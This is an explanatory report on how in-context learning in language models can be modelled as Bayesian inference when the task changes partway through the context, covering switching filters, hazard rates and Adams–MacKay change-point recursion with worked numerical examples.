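# In-context learning when the task changes partway through the context

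## How in-context learning is explained when the task stays fixed

In-context learning is when a language model adapts to a task using the text it receives as input (its context), without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt contains two complete sentences, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the start of a third, "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". The task isn't named in the prompt, and nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to learn from examples.

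A widely held explanation treats the prompt as evidence about the hidden task that generated it. Training has left the model with expectations about which tasks are common, and its prediction approximates what a statistician would compute by weighing the candidate tasks against the text so far. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first version of this idea. Their version and most of its successors assume that one task generates the whole context, so this report calls the explanation the fixed-task account. The assumption suits a list of six examples much better than a long conversation or an agent's log of several hundred steps.

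### The Bayesian terms on a small prompt

The latent task is the unobserved rule or goal that generates the text. Suppose the prompt above has only two possible tasks, "give the person's nationality" and "give the person's occupation". The numbers that follow are invented. The prior is the probability of each task before any examples are given. If sentences like this more often continue with an occupation, the prior might be 0.7 for occupation and 0.3 for nationality.

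The likelihood is the probability of the observed text under a given task. "German" after "Albert Einstein was" has likelihood 0.9 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task, since a sentence that gives an occupation occasionally starts with a nationality, as in "German physicist". Multiplying each task's prior by its likelihood gives 0.27 for nationality and 0.07 for occupation. Dividing each product by their sum gives the posterior, the probability of each task given the observed text, which is 0.79 for nationality. After "Indian", with the same likelihoods, it rises to 0.97.

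The prediction for Marie Curie then averages over both tasks:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} p(y \mid x, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the next word and $\tau$ is the task. The weighted average over tasks is called the posterior predictive distribution, and computing it is called Bayesian model averaging. If the nationality task gives "Polish" a probability of 0.9 and the occupation task gives it 0.1, the weighted average is 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.88.

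The textbook-style treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that the network learns the compute-intensive inference rule once, in pretraining, and reuses it on every prompt. The network is not thought to carry out this sum with an explicit list of tasks. The learned rule also reflects the pretraining mixture's assumptions about tasks, which matters a good deal if that mixture seldom contains a change of task.

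Model selection is an alternative to averaging in which the prediction comes from the single most probable hypothesis. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) consider it in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*. They gave GPT-3.5 coin-flip sequences that repeated a short pattern, and its output jumped from random-looking flips to near-deterministic repetition as the sequence grew. They read the jump as a sign of selection, but averaging could also produce it, because an average also follows an S-shaped curve, which is steep when each observation carries much evidence. Both procedures start from the same posterior, and both assume that a single unobserved program generated the whole sequence.

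### One concept per document

Xie and colleagues use the word "concept", written θ, for the latent task. To generate a document, their model draws one concept from the prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that occupies one of several unobserved states, emits a token (a word or a piece of one) and then moves to another state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The probability of a document of $T$ tokens is

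$$p(o_1,\dots,o_T) = \int p(o_1,\dots,o_T \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

In the hidden Markov model, the hidden state changes from token to token while the task stays fixed. In GINC, the synthetic dataset that accompanies the theory, each hidden state pairs an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality. A table of ten entities by ten properties supplies the token for each pair. The entity stays the same from one step to the next with probability at least 0.9, while the property changes quickly. The concept, which plays the role of the task, is the matrix of probabilities for those property changes. One concept tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, and another runs through the properties differently. The concept stays the same for all 10,240 tokens of a training document.

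A prompt consists of $n$ independent examples followed by a test input, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Every example has the same length $k$, starts from a freshly drawn hidden state and comes from the same concept θ\*. The transitions between examples make these prompts unlike the training text. Biographies go from name to nationality to occupation, and rarely go from one person's nationality ("German") straight to another person's name ("Mahatma Gandhi"). Each example therefore provides evidence about the concept, but the transitions add some misleading evidence.

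The posterior concentrates on θ\* if the first outweighs the second. For every other concept θ, Xie and colleagues require

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \| \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{start}^{\theta} + \epsilon_{delim}^{\theta}$$

The left side sums the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the $k$ tokens of an example. At each token, this is how much higher the log-likelihood is under the true concept than under the wrong one, on average. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter. If each token contributes 0.5 on average and the two error terms total 3, examples need at least seven tokens. With ten tokens, the net gain is 2 per example, and after five examples the weight of the wrong concept relative to the true one has shrunk by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. As $n$ grows, the predictor becomes as accurate as one that knows θ\*. If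 the condition fails for some concept, that concept's predictions must be close to those of the true concept, and under further assumptions the excess error shrinks roughly as 1/k.

The experiments on GINC support the claim that in-context learning depends on concepts. It failed when the training data contained only one concept or had random transitions, and when the prompt came from a concept outside the training family. With a vocabulary of 50 and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer transformer (the network type behind current language models) reached 60% accuracy, a 16-layer transformer reached 85%, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, reached 96%. The concept stayed the same throughout each prompt in these experiments.

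### Later results of the same kind

Later theoretical work made this account more precise while still assuming that the task stays fixed. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* includes an information-theoretic analysis that bounds the error by $\log(N)/\tau$ for a mixture of $N$ components and a context of length $\tau$. Identifying the component adds a fixed amount of total error, so the average error falls as the context grows. A context with several tasks would add this kind of error more than once.

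Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) give the most explicit recent statement in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. For each prompt, they draw a task type (linear regression, for example), one function of that type, and noisy input-output pairs that all come from that function. They split the squared error into two parts. The first is the distance between the network and the ideal Bayesian predictor, which better pretraining can reduce. The second can be reduced only by more examples, and the portion of it due to not knowing the task type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In their experiment with two families of functions, about three examples were often enough to identify the family.

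That speed requires each new observation to lower, on average, the likelihood of every wrong task type relative to the true one. After a task switch, new observations instead favour a type that had been wrong. Wakayama and Suzuki prove their pretraining bound for a transformer that could not detect the switch, because it averages the features of all examples with equal weight and has no record of which came last. They justify this design on the grounds that the examples are independent given the function, but acknowledge that when examples depend on each other, their order can matter and non-uniform attention may be needed.

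*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) puts several tasks into one context, but the task stays fixed within each dataset. The context starts with a number of datasets, each with its own latent variable, that convey the prior. The dataset of the target task follows. The datasets have a fixed size, so the layout shows where each one ends.

### Thirty observations for A, then thirty for B

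With two candidate tasks, Bayes' rule takes its simplest form in odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write it as

$$\log \frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} + \log \frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid B)}$$

and build on it a model of how a language model takes on a persona from up to 128 example answers. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on held-out data. There was one departure from the textbook: evidence added up more slowly than in proportion to the number of examples. The calculation below uses the textbook rule, in which every observation counts in full.

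Suppose task A produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and task B does the same with the probabilities reversed. Each 1 then multiplies the odds for A by 4, and each 0 divides them by 4. If the priors are even and thirty 1s arrive, the odds for A reach $4^{30}$, about $10^{18}$ to one. The task then switches to B, and 0s arrive.

| 0s since the switch | Odds A : B | Probability of A | Predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 |
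|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10¹⁸ : 1 | almost 1 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 : 1 | 0.999999 | 0.200 |
| 28 | 16 : 1 | 0.94 | 0.235 |
| 30 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 32 | 1 : 16 | 0.06 | 0.765 |

It takes thirty contrary observations to get back to even odds. If the first stretch had been 300 observations long, it would take 300. Starting with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of B would reduce either number by only about five. These figures assume that every observation after the switch points to B. But a source of type B emits a 1 a fifth of the time, so the net progress is 0.6 per observation, and offsetting a lead of thirty takes fifty observations on average.

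Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. Over the sixty observations in the example, the fixed-task predictor's total log loss is 60 bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the active task throughout. About 1 bit of this regret comes from the first stretch, where the predictor has to find out that the task is A, and the other 59 come from the second.

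In the last column, the prediction barely changes for more than twenty observations and then switches within four. The predictor has no mechanism for detecting change, and the switch happens only once the new observations outweigh the old ones. Someone testing a model could mistake this for sudden detection of a change. The sign of a fixed-task assumption is that recovery time grows in proportion to the length of the first segment. When the same calculation allows switching, as in the next section, the prediction recovers far sooner.

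### Why the order makes no difference

If observations are independent given the task, the likelihood of the whole context is a product with one factor per observation, so it does not depend on their order. Thirty 1s followed by thirty 0s therefore give even odds for the next symbol, as do sixty strictly alternating symbols or any shuffle of them. To a human reader, the first sequence strongly suggests a switch at position 31, but the fixed-task posterior contains no information about it.

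A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that many influential accounts, including that of Xie and colleagues, assume exchangeable examples, often without stating it. They also recall de Finetti's theorem, which shows that, under mild conditions, every exchangeable sequence can be described by a prior over tasks and independent draws given the task. Since independent draws given a fixed task are also exchangeable, the two assumptions are equivalent under those conditions, and no choice of prior over tasks will make such a predictor give recent examples more weight.

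The fixed-task account can cover a switch if its hypotheses include tasks that change, such as "A for thirty observations, then B". *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) defines tasks this way, as a set of change points with a symbol probability for each segment, and trains networks on the resulting data. But the observations are then no longer identically distributed given the task, and the task is fixed only in the sense that the whole sequence of segments counts as one task. For contrast, the paper describes the KT estimator, a standard predictor for a source with one unknown, constant probability. After $n$ observations, it predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + ½)/(n + 1). Thirty 1s bring its prediction to 0.98, and thirty 0s then bring it back to 0.5. Because the early 1s stay in the count, it needs 274 0s in total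 after the switch to get down to 0.1, even if no more 1s arrive.

Trained networks do respond to the order of examples, though not necessarily for good reasons. On GINC, the accuracy of a 4-layer transformer varied by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples, all from one concept. Some of this variation could be legitimate, because the training distribution of Xie and colleagues links neighbouring examples through the hidden state at the delimiter, so they are only approximately independent. Falck and colleagues tested exchangeability more directly. If it holds, the forecast for a later observation, averaged over whatever comes in between, must equal the forecast for the next one. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this in some settings, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Strictly, the test rules out only Bayesian prediction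 for a fixed source. A reasoner who allowed for a change of task would also fail it, because they would be less sure about the tenth observation ahead than about the next. The sources in those experiments were constant, so the violations were errors and are not evidence that those models, which are now old, could follow a real switch.

### Where the assumption breaks

An agent's task can change when the agent moves to another subgoal. The overall objective may stay the same, but the rule that governs the next action changes with the subgoal. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses subgoals as checkpoints toward a final objective in web navigation. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the agent splits its task and opens a branch for each sub-task with a tool call, so the tool call marks the switch.

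A user can also revise a request. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) contains 315 tasks from banking, retail and airline service, each with an explicit sequence of goals for the simulated customer. Earlier turns in such a conversation are sound evidence of the customer's goal at the time, but they may be a poor guide to the current one.

The environment can also change while the goal stays the same. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in settings that evolve independently of what the agent does. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) comes closest to the example with A and B. Its agents choose among four graded actions in a series of cases, and in the dynamic version the rule that links a case to the best action drifts partway through. One relevant factor replaces another, and a second factor reverses its direction. Agents are not told about the drift, so they can detect it only from outcomes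 that stop fitting the earlier pattern.

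## Models in which the task can change

A model that allows for task switches replaces the single latent task with a sequence of tasks, one for each observation. If $\tau_t$ is the task active at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the observation, the joint probability is

$$p(\tau_{1:T}, o_{1:T}) = p(\tau_1)\,p(o_1 \mid \tau_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(\tau_t \mid \tau_{t-1})\,p(o_t \mid \tau_t)$$

For real text, the last factor would also depend on the preceding words. The new part is $p(\tau_t \mid \tau_{t-1})$, the transition rule from one task to the next. If the rule always keeps the old task, the model reduces to the fixed-task account. Any model of a changing context must specify this rule, and the early choices restrict the later ones.

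### Recurring tasks or fresh ones

The tasks may come from a finite set, so that an old one can return. The sequence of tasks is then a Markov chain and the whole model is a hidden Markov model. Unlike in the model of Xie and colleagues, the hidden state here is the task itself. With $K$ tasks, the simplest transition rule is

$$p(\tau_t \mid \tau_{t-1}) = \begin{cases} 1-h & \text{if } \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} \\ h/(K-1) & \text{for each other task} \end{cases}$$

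The hazard rate $h$ is the prior probability that the task switches at the next step.

Alternatively, every segment gets a new task of its own. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, give the standard version. Within a segment, the observations are independent draws from a distribution with parameters $\eta$, and each segment's $\eta$ is an independent draw from the same prior:

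$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 1-h \\ \text{a fresh draw from } p(\eta) & \text{with probability } h \end{cases}$$

One of their datasets consists of 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well. The mean jumps whenever the drill enters another layer of rock, and there is no reason to expect a new layer to have the same mean as an earlier one.

The choice determines how much remains to be learned after a switch. In the running example, task A produces mostly 1s and task B mostly 0s. A predictor that is certain A has ended can immediately give a 0 a probability of 0.8, since B is the only alternative. Now suppose that each segment instead draws its own probability of a 1, uniformly between 0 and 1. A predictor that is certain of the switch then starts the new segment by giving a 0 a probability of 0.5. If the first $n$ symbols of the segment are all 0s, that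 probability rises to $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which reaches 0.8 after three symbols.

The two models differ most when switches are very frequent. With two recurring tasks and a hazard rate near 1, the tasks alternate, so an observation from one task is good evidence that the other comes next. The last observation is almost no help in predicting the next if each switch brings a fresh task. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* analyzes the fresh-task case for a predictor that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. The best fraction tends to rise with the hazard rate, but at very high rates it drops to nearly zero, because the best guess is then the average over many segments.

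### When a switch is due

A constant hazard rate makes segment lengths geometric, with a mean of $1/h$. At $h = 0.01$, the mean is 100 steps, half of all segments end within 69, and the most probable length is one step. This last property fits many real tasks poorly. For example, an agent filling in a form with five fields is unlikely to move on after the first field and very likely to do so after the fifth.

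Adams and MacKay therefore let the hazard rate depend on the run length, the number of observations since the last change point. If $P_{gap}(g)$ is the prior probability that a segment has length $g$, then

$$H(r) = \frac{P_{gap}(r)}{\sum_{g \ge r} P_{gap}(g)}$$

The hazard rate at length $r$ is the share of segments that end at length $r$ among those that get that far. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on sequences of thirty input-output pairs in which the first task ended after anywhere from 10 to 20 pairs, with equal probability. The hazard rate is therefore zero up to the ninth pair, 1/11 at the tenth, 1/6 at the fifteenth and 1 at the twentieth, if the switch has not happened by then. A predictor that assumes a constant rate would allow for a switch during the first nine pairs, when none can happen, and would still be uncertain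 after the twentieth, when the switch has always happened. With the more realistic varying rate, the predictor must track probabilities for the run length as well as the active task, using the recursion given in the next section.

Papers also define the probability of a switch differently. Some use the probability that the task changes to a different one, as this report does, while others use the probability of a redraw that may return the same task. With two equally likely tasks, half of all redraws return the same task, so a redraw probability of 0.02 corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.01.

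### Jumps, drift and what carries over

So far the task has jumped. It can also drift. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study linear regression in which the weights $w$, which link inputs to outputs, follow a first-order autoregressive process:

$$w_i = \rho\, w_{i-1} + e_i$$

Here $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and $e_i$ is random noise. They also describe deterministic drift, in which the function changes smoothly with position. A predictor can extrapolate deterministic drift, while random drift only makes old observations gradually less informative.

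Drift and jumps can be hard to tell apart because both can produce the same correlations between weights over time. If $\rho = 0.99$ and there is just enough noise to keep the spread of the weights constant, weights 100 steps apart have a correlation of $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. A change-point model with fresh draws and a hazard rate of 0.01 gives the same correlation, since $0.99^{100}$ is also the probability of no switch in 100 steps. The best linear predictor is therefore the same for both. But under drift, every observation from 100 steps ago has lost some of its relevance, whereas under jumps it is as informative as a new one in 37% of sequences and uninformative in the rest, and recent data help to show which case applies. Averaging a network's behaviour over sequences with switches in random places hides this difference, so a test has to align the sequences at the change point.

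Drift also implies that the old task is informative about the new one. A model with jumps can assume this or not. Adams and MacKay assume that the old task is uninformative, but engineers often assume that it is informative. For example, *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a system whose state evolves as usual except for one jump, added to the current state at an unknown time. Dudley and colleagues include a variant in which the new weights are the old ones with the sign reversed, plus a little noise. Suppose there is a single weight, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. After the pairs before the switch, the estimate of the weight is 2 with a variance of 0.1, and the noise added in the reversal has a variance of 0.05. The right starting point after the switch is then −2 with a variance of 0.15, whereas a predictor that discards everything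 before the switch restarts from 0 with a variance of 1.

Dudley and colleagues found that a transformer trained on this variant, and given the position of the change point, closely matched a predictor that does this calculation. Discarding old evidence after a switch is optimal only if the tasks are independent. In a hidden Markov model, the transition rule can encode the same kind of dependence, for example by making "book the flight" more likely than "cancel the flight" to follow "find a flight".

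### Subgoals within a goal

Tasks can also be nested, with a goal $g$ that stays fixed while a subgoal $z_t$ changes according to $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, g)$. The current subgoal determines the next action. If an agent has been searching for flights to Lisbon and moves on to hotels, its flight searches are of little use for predicting its next click, but they are still evidence that the trip is to Lisbon. A model with only one level cannot discard the evidence about the old subgoal and still keep the evidence about the goal.

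*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared such models as accounts of how people infer goals. In its opening example, a woman stops in the street, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind or finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. In the experiments, groups of 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. One model assumed a fixed goal, another a goal that could change after any action, and a third a fixed final goal with a possible subgoal on the way.

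When people judged the current goal, their ratings correlated at 0.97 with the changing-goal model, 0.93 with the subgoal model and 0.82 with the fixed-goal model. The gap widened when people saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point, with correlations of 0.95, 0.58 and 0.57 respectively. The subgoal and fixed-goal models had to give the same final goal for every point on a path, but people's judgments varied between points. *Modeling human understanding of complex intentional action* (2017) studies behaviour made of several subtasks, where an observer has to infer how the subtasks are structured as well as the goal.

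### Announced switches and the three cases

A model can be given different amounts of information about when the task switches. Dudley and colleagues distinguish four levels: no information, an interval that contains the change point, its exact position in advance, and notice just after the switch. In their regression test, the task switched after the twelfth pair. The network given the exact position in advance did better than the others even before the switch, because its predictions did not have to allow for a possible change. At the switch, the other networks' errors rose sharply. The network notified afterwards matched the best one after a single step, while the rest needed several more observations.

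The three ways an agent's context can change, listed at the end of the previous section, require different models. The table gives a sensible starting point for each.

| Choice | Changed subgoal | Revised request | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the new task | mostly a recurring set | fresh, but close to the old task | usually fresh |
| Hazard rate | rises as the subgoal nears completion | zero within a user's turn, positive between turns | roughly constant |
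| Form of change | jump | jump | jump or drift |
| Old task informs the new | through the usual order of steps | strongly | depends on the cause |
| Nested | yes | sometimes | no, since the goal stays the same |
| Marked | often, by a tool call | usually, by the user | seldom |

A user who asks for a cheaper flight on the same dates has changed one constraint and kept the rest. A change-point model with independent segments would discard the dates and the destination, while a model with a fixed task would keep the old price. When the environment changes, assuming independent segments is the safer default, though it can discard useful information, as it would for the factor in AdaExploreBench that reverses direction.

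### The switching filter for two tasks

The switching filter computes beliefs about the active task one observation at a time. Let $b_t$ be the probability of task B after $t$ observations. The first step allows for a switch before the next observation arrives. B can be active because it was active and stayed, or because A was active and gave way:

$$\tilde b_{t+1} = (1-h)\,b_t + h\,(1-b_t)$$

The second step is Bayes' rule, with $\tilde b_{t+1}$ as the prior:

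$$b_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde b_{t+1}\;p(o_{t+1} \mid B)}{\tilde b_{t+1}\;p(o_{t+1} \mid B) + (1-\tilde b_{t+1})\;p(o_{t+1} \mid A)}$$

Earlier observations matter only through $b_t$, because each observation depends only on the task active at that moment. When $h = 0$, the first step changes nothing and the filter reduces to the fixed-task calculation.

In the running example, each 1 favours A by a factor of 4 and each 0 favours B by the same factor. With a hazard rate of 0.01 and even starting odds, the belief in B is 0.2 after one 1 and 0.061 after two. By the eighth 1 it has settled at 0.0034, where it stays through the thirtieth. At the first 0, the transition raises the belief in B from 0.0034 to 0.0133, and the likelihood then raises it to 4 × 0.0133 / (4 × 0.0133 + 0.9867) = 0.051.

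| 0s since the switch | Belief in B | Predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 | The same prediction with a fixed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.208 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.236 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.326 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.809 | 0.682 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.760 | 0.200 |

Belief in B passes one half at the third 0 instead of the thirtieth. The filter's regret over all sixty symbols is 7.7 bits, compared with 60. About 1.4 bits of the 7.7 come from the first thirty symbols, which is 0.4 more than with a fixed task because the filter allowed for a switch while the task was stable.

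The recovery is fast because the transition step puts a floor under the belief in the inactive task. Rearranged, it reads $\tilde b = h + (1-2h)\,b$, which is never less than $h$ as long as $h$ is below one half. However many 1s have arrived, B has a probability of at least 0.01 before the next symbol. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, write the same filter in log odds. If $L$ is the log odds for the currently favoured task, the transition turns it into

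$$\psi(L) = L + \log\!\left[\frac{1-h}{h} + e^{-L}\right] - \log\!\left[\frac{1-h}{h} + e^{L}\right]$$

and the log likelihood ratio of the new observation is then added. For large $L$, this levels off at $\log[(1-h)/h]$, which for a hazard rate of 0.01 means odds of 99 to 1. Near even odds it shrinks $L$ by a factor of about $1-2h$, which resembles the discounting of old evidence in the next section.

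Since the lead cannot grow beyond this ceiling, recovery time hardly depends on the length of the first segment. The filter is in almost the same state after three hundred 1s as after eight. Recovery time depends instead on the logarithm of the hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 0.001, belief in B passes one half at the fifth 0, and at one in a million it does so at the tenth. Even a tiny probability of change therefore makes a large difference to recovery time.

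When the text marks a switch, the filter changes $h$ for one step. If the cue reliably marks a switch, $h$ is 1 and the two beliefs swap values. A weaker cue, such as "by the way", might raise $h$ from 0.01 to 0.3. A single 0 after that cue then brings the belief in B to 0.63.

### The price of a high hazard rate

Task A emits a 0 a fifth of the time, so a 0 is often noise. A high hazard rate makes the filter treat it as a change of task. The next table shows what happens after a long run of 1s.

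| Hazard rate | Predicted probability of another 1 | Belief in B after a single 0 | 0s in a row until B passes one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.051 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.653 | 0.56 | 1 |

With a switch probability of 0.2 per symbol, a single 0 after a long run of 1s is enough to make B the more probable task, even though A produces a 0 every five symbols on average. After such a run, the filter also gives the next 1 a probability of only 0.65, while the true value under A is 0.8. With a switch probability of 0.01, B becomes more probable only after at least three 0s in a row, which A produces from any given position with a probability of 0.008. At 0.5, the filter ignores all earlier symbols when it predicts the next one.

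Whether one of these rates is too high or too low depends on how often the source switches tasks. If tasks switch every five steps on average, 0.2 is correct, and a single 0 is good reason to suspect a switch. Glaze and colleagues found that the trade-off between detecting changes and ignoring noise is worst when each observation carries little evidence, and fades as the evidence gets stronger. If A and B almost never produced the same symbol, one observation would be enough to identify the current task at nearly any hazard rate.

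### Any recovery time fits some hazard rate

The same flexibility makes it hard to show that a network is Bayesian. Suppose its predictions switch after $n$ contrary observations. In the example, a hazard rate of 0.2 gives $n = 1$, 0.1 gives 2, 0.01 gives 3, one in a million gives 10, and zero gives 30. If the hazard rate can be chosen after seeing the results, no value of $n$ from 1 to 30 counts against the claim. A hazard rate that varies with run length can fit even more results.

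Taken to the limit, the claim becomes empty. Any predictor that gives a probability $q$ to each next symbol defines a distribution over whole sequences by multiplication:

$$p(o_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(o_t \mid o_{1:t-1})$$

For a source with this distribution, the predictor's outputs are exactly the Bayesian ones, however odd they look. The exchangeability test of Falck and colleagues could refute the account in which the task is fixed. It can't refute an account that allows the task to switch, so the prior in that account has to be constrained in some other way.

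Baker and colleagues fitted the probability of a goal change to people's ratings and got 0.25 when people judged the current goal but 0.65 when they looked back on nearly the same paths. They suggest that looking back made people more likely to infer changes. This is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after fitting the model. They also point out that adding subgoals can always make a goal fit an observed path better, until it reproduces the path. They used cross-validation to guard against overfitting, which shows that a fitted value carries over to other data from the same experiment but not where the value came from.

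*Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* likewise fits a hazard rate to each subject's predictions, separately for each condition. This is a reasonable way to describe differences between people, but a good fit of this kind is weak evidence that they are Bayesian. Glaze and colleagues have a stronger argument. They varied the true rate between 0.05 and 0.95 from one block of trials to the next, without telling their subjects what it was. The fitted rates correlated with the true ones at 0.72. The fitting procedure did not guarantee this correlation, so it is evidence that people had imperfectly learned the rate.

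With a network trained from scratch, the experimenter can do better still, because the training data fix the hazard rate before the network makes its first prediction. Nobody knows the rate implied by a large language model's training text, so the best option there is to estimate it from one kind of behaviour and use it to predict another. For example, if a recovery time of three suggests a rate of 0.01, a lone 0 should raise the predicted probability of another 0 from 0.208 to only 0.236. At the same rate, if the likelihood ratio per observation falls from 4 to 2, belief in B should pass one half at the sixth contrary observation. A network that fails these checks does not have that filter, whatever its recovery time.

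The predictor may also have to learn the hazard rate from the context. *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) adds a level to the model for this purpose. The modeler then chooses a prior over the hazard rate, and the data constrain the rate. A long stretch without a switch is evidence that switches are rare, so a test should look for recovery time that grows with the length of the first segment, though only logarithmically. With a uniform prior over the hazard rate, the estimate is about 1/32 after 30 steps without a switch and about 1/302 after 300. With those rates in the filter, recovery takes three observations after 30 steps and four after 300.

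## Computing predictions when the change point is unknown

The two-task filter tracks a single number, the belief in task B, because both tasks are specified in advance. If every segment has a new task, the predictor has to learn that task from the observations since the last change point, whose position is unknown. The exact Bayesian prediction averages over all the ways of dividing the context into segments. Sixty observations have 59 gaps between them, so there are $2^{59}$ possible segmentations. But if segments are independent, all segmentations with the same last change point give the same prediction for the next observation. The predictor therefore needs only a probability for each run length, which is the number of observations since the last change point, and sixty observations allow only 61 run lengths.

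### The run-length recursion

Adams and MacKay turn this into an algorithm that processes one observation at a time. For each run length, it stores the joint probability of that run length and everything observed so far. A run length of 0 means a segment has just ended and the next observation will start a new one.

When $o_t$ arrives, the algorithm first computes how probable it was under each run length $r$, using only the last $r$ observations before it. Call this $\pi_t(r)$. For $r = 0$ it comes from the prior alone. Each run can then continue or end. If it continues, its weight moves up to the next run length, which is the growth message:

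$$p(r_t = r+1,\, o_{1:t}) = p(r_{t-1} = r,\, o_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;[1 - H(r+1)]$$

If it ends, its weight goes to run length 0, which collects a contribution from every run. This is the reset message:

$$p(r_t = 0,\, o_{1:t}) = \sum_r p(r_{t-1} = r,\, o_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;H(r+1)$$

The sum of all the weights is the probability of the whole context under the model, which is useful for comparing one model with another. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the run-length posterior. The prediction for the next observation is then a mixture, with one component for each run length:

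$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_r p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{last } r \text{ observations})\; p(r_t = r \mid o_{1:t})$$

The hazard function takes $r+1$ because the run already includes $o_t$ when it can end. Adams and MacKay's equation uses this index, but their algorithm listing uses $H(r)$. The two agree when the hazard rate is constant. In the experiment of Dudley and colleagues, where the first task lasted 10 to 20 pairs, using $H(r)$ would place every possible switch one pair too late.

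The recursion also needs an initial distribution over run lengths. If the first observation starts a segment, run length 0 has probability 1. If the record begins partway through a segment, as when software keeps only the latest part of a long log, the initial distribution is derived from the prior over segment lengths.

### Eight heads, then tails

Suppose each segment has its own coin, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads, and the hazard rate is 0.1. After $a$ heads and $b$ tails in a segment, the predicted probability of another head in that segment is $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$. The sequence starts with eight heads, followed by tails.

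Comparing just two segmentations is a useful step before running the full recursion. If there was no change, the probability of eight heads and then a tail is 1/90. If the only change came right after the heads, the eight heads have probability 1/9 and the tail 1/2, so the whole sequence has probability 1/18. The sequence is therefore 5 times as probable with the change as without it. The prior odds of a change at that gap are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 5/9, or 0.56. A second tail raises this ratio to 18.3 and the posterior odds to 2.04, and a third raises them to 55 and 6.11.

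The recursion adds up many more histories. After the eight heads, it gives run length 8 a probability of 0.637, run length 0 a probability of 0.1, and the lengths in between the remaining 0.263. The first tail has probability 1/10 if the run length is 8 and 1/2 if it is 0, so the growth messages are 0.637 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.057 and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045. Dividing each by the tail's total probability over all run lengths, 0.167, gives a probability of 0.34 that there has been no change and 0.27 that the current segment began with the tail.

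| Tails so far | Odds of a single change after the heads against no change | Posterior: current segment began after the heads | Posterior: no change at all | Predicted probability of another tail | The same with a fixed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

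The ratio of the two posterior columns after one tail is 0.78 rather than 0.56, because a segment that began with the tail is also compatible with extra changes among the heads. A correct implementation will therefore differ from the simple odds. After three tails, a predictor that knew where the change was would give another tail a probability of 0.8, so uncertainty about the change point still lowers this probability at that stage.

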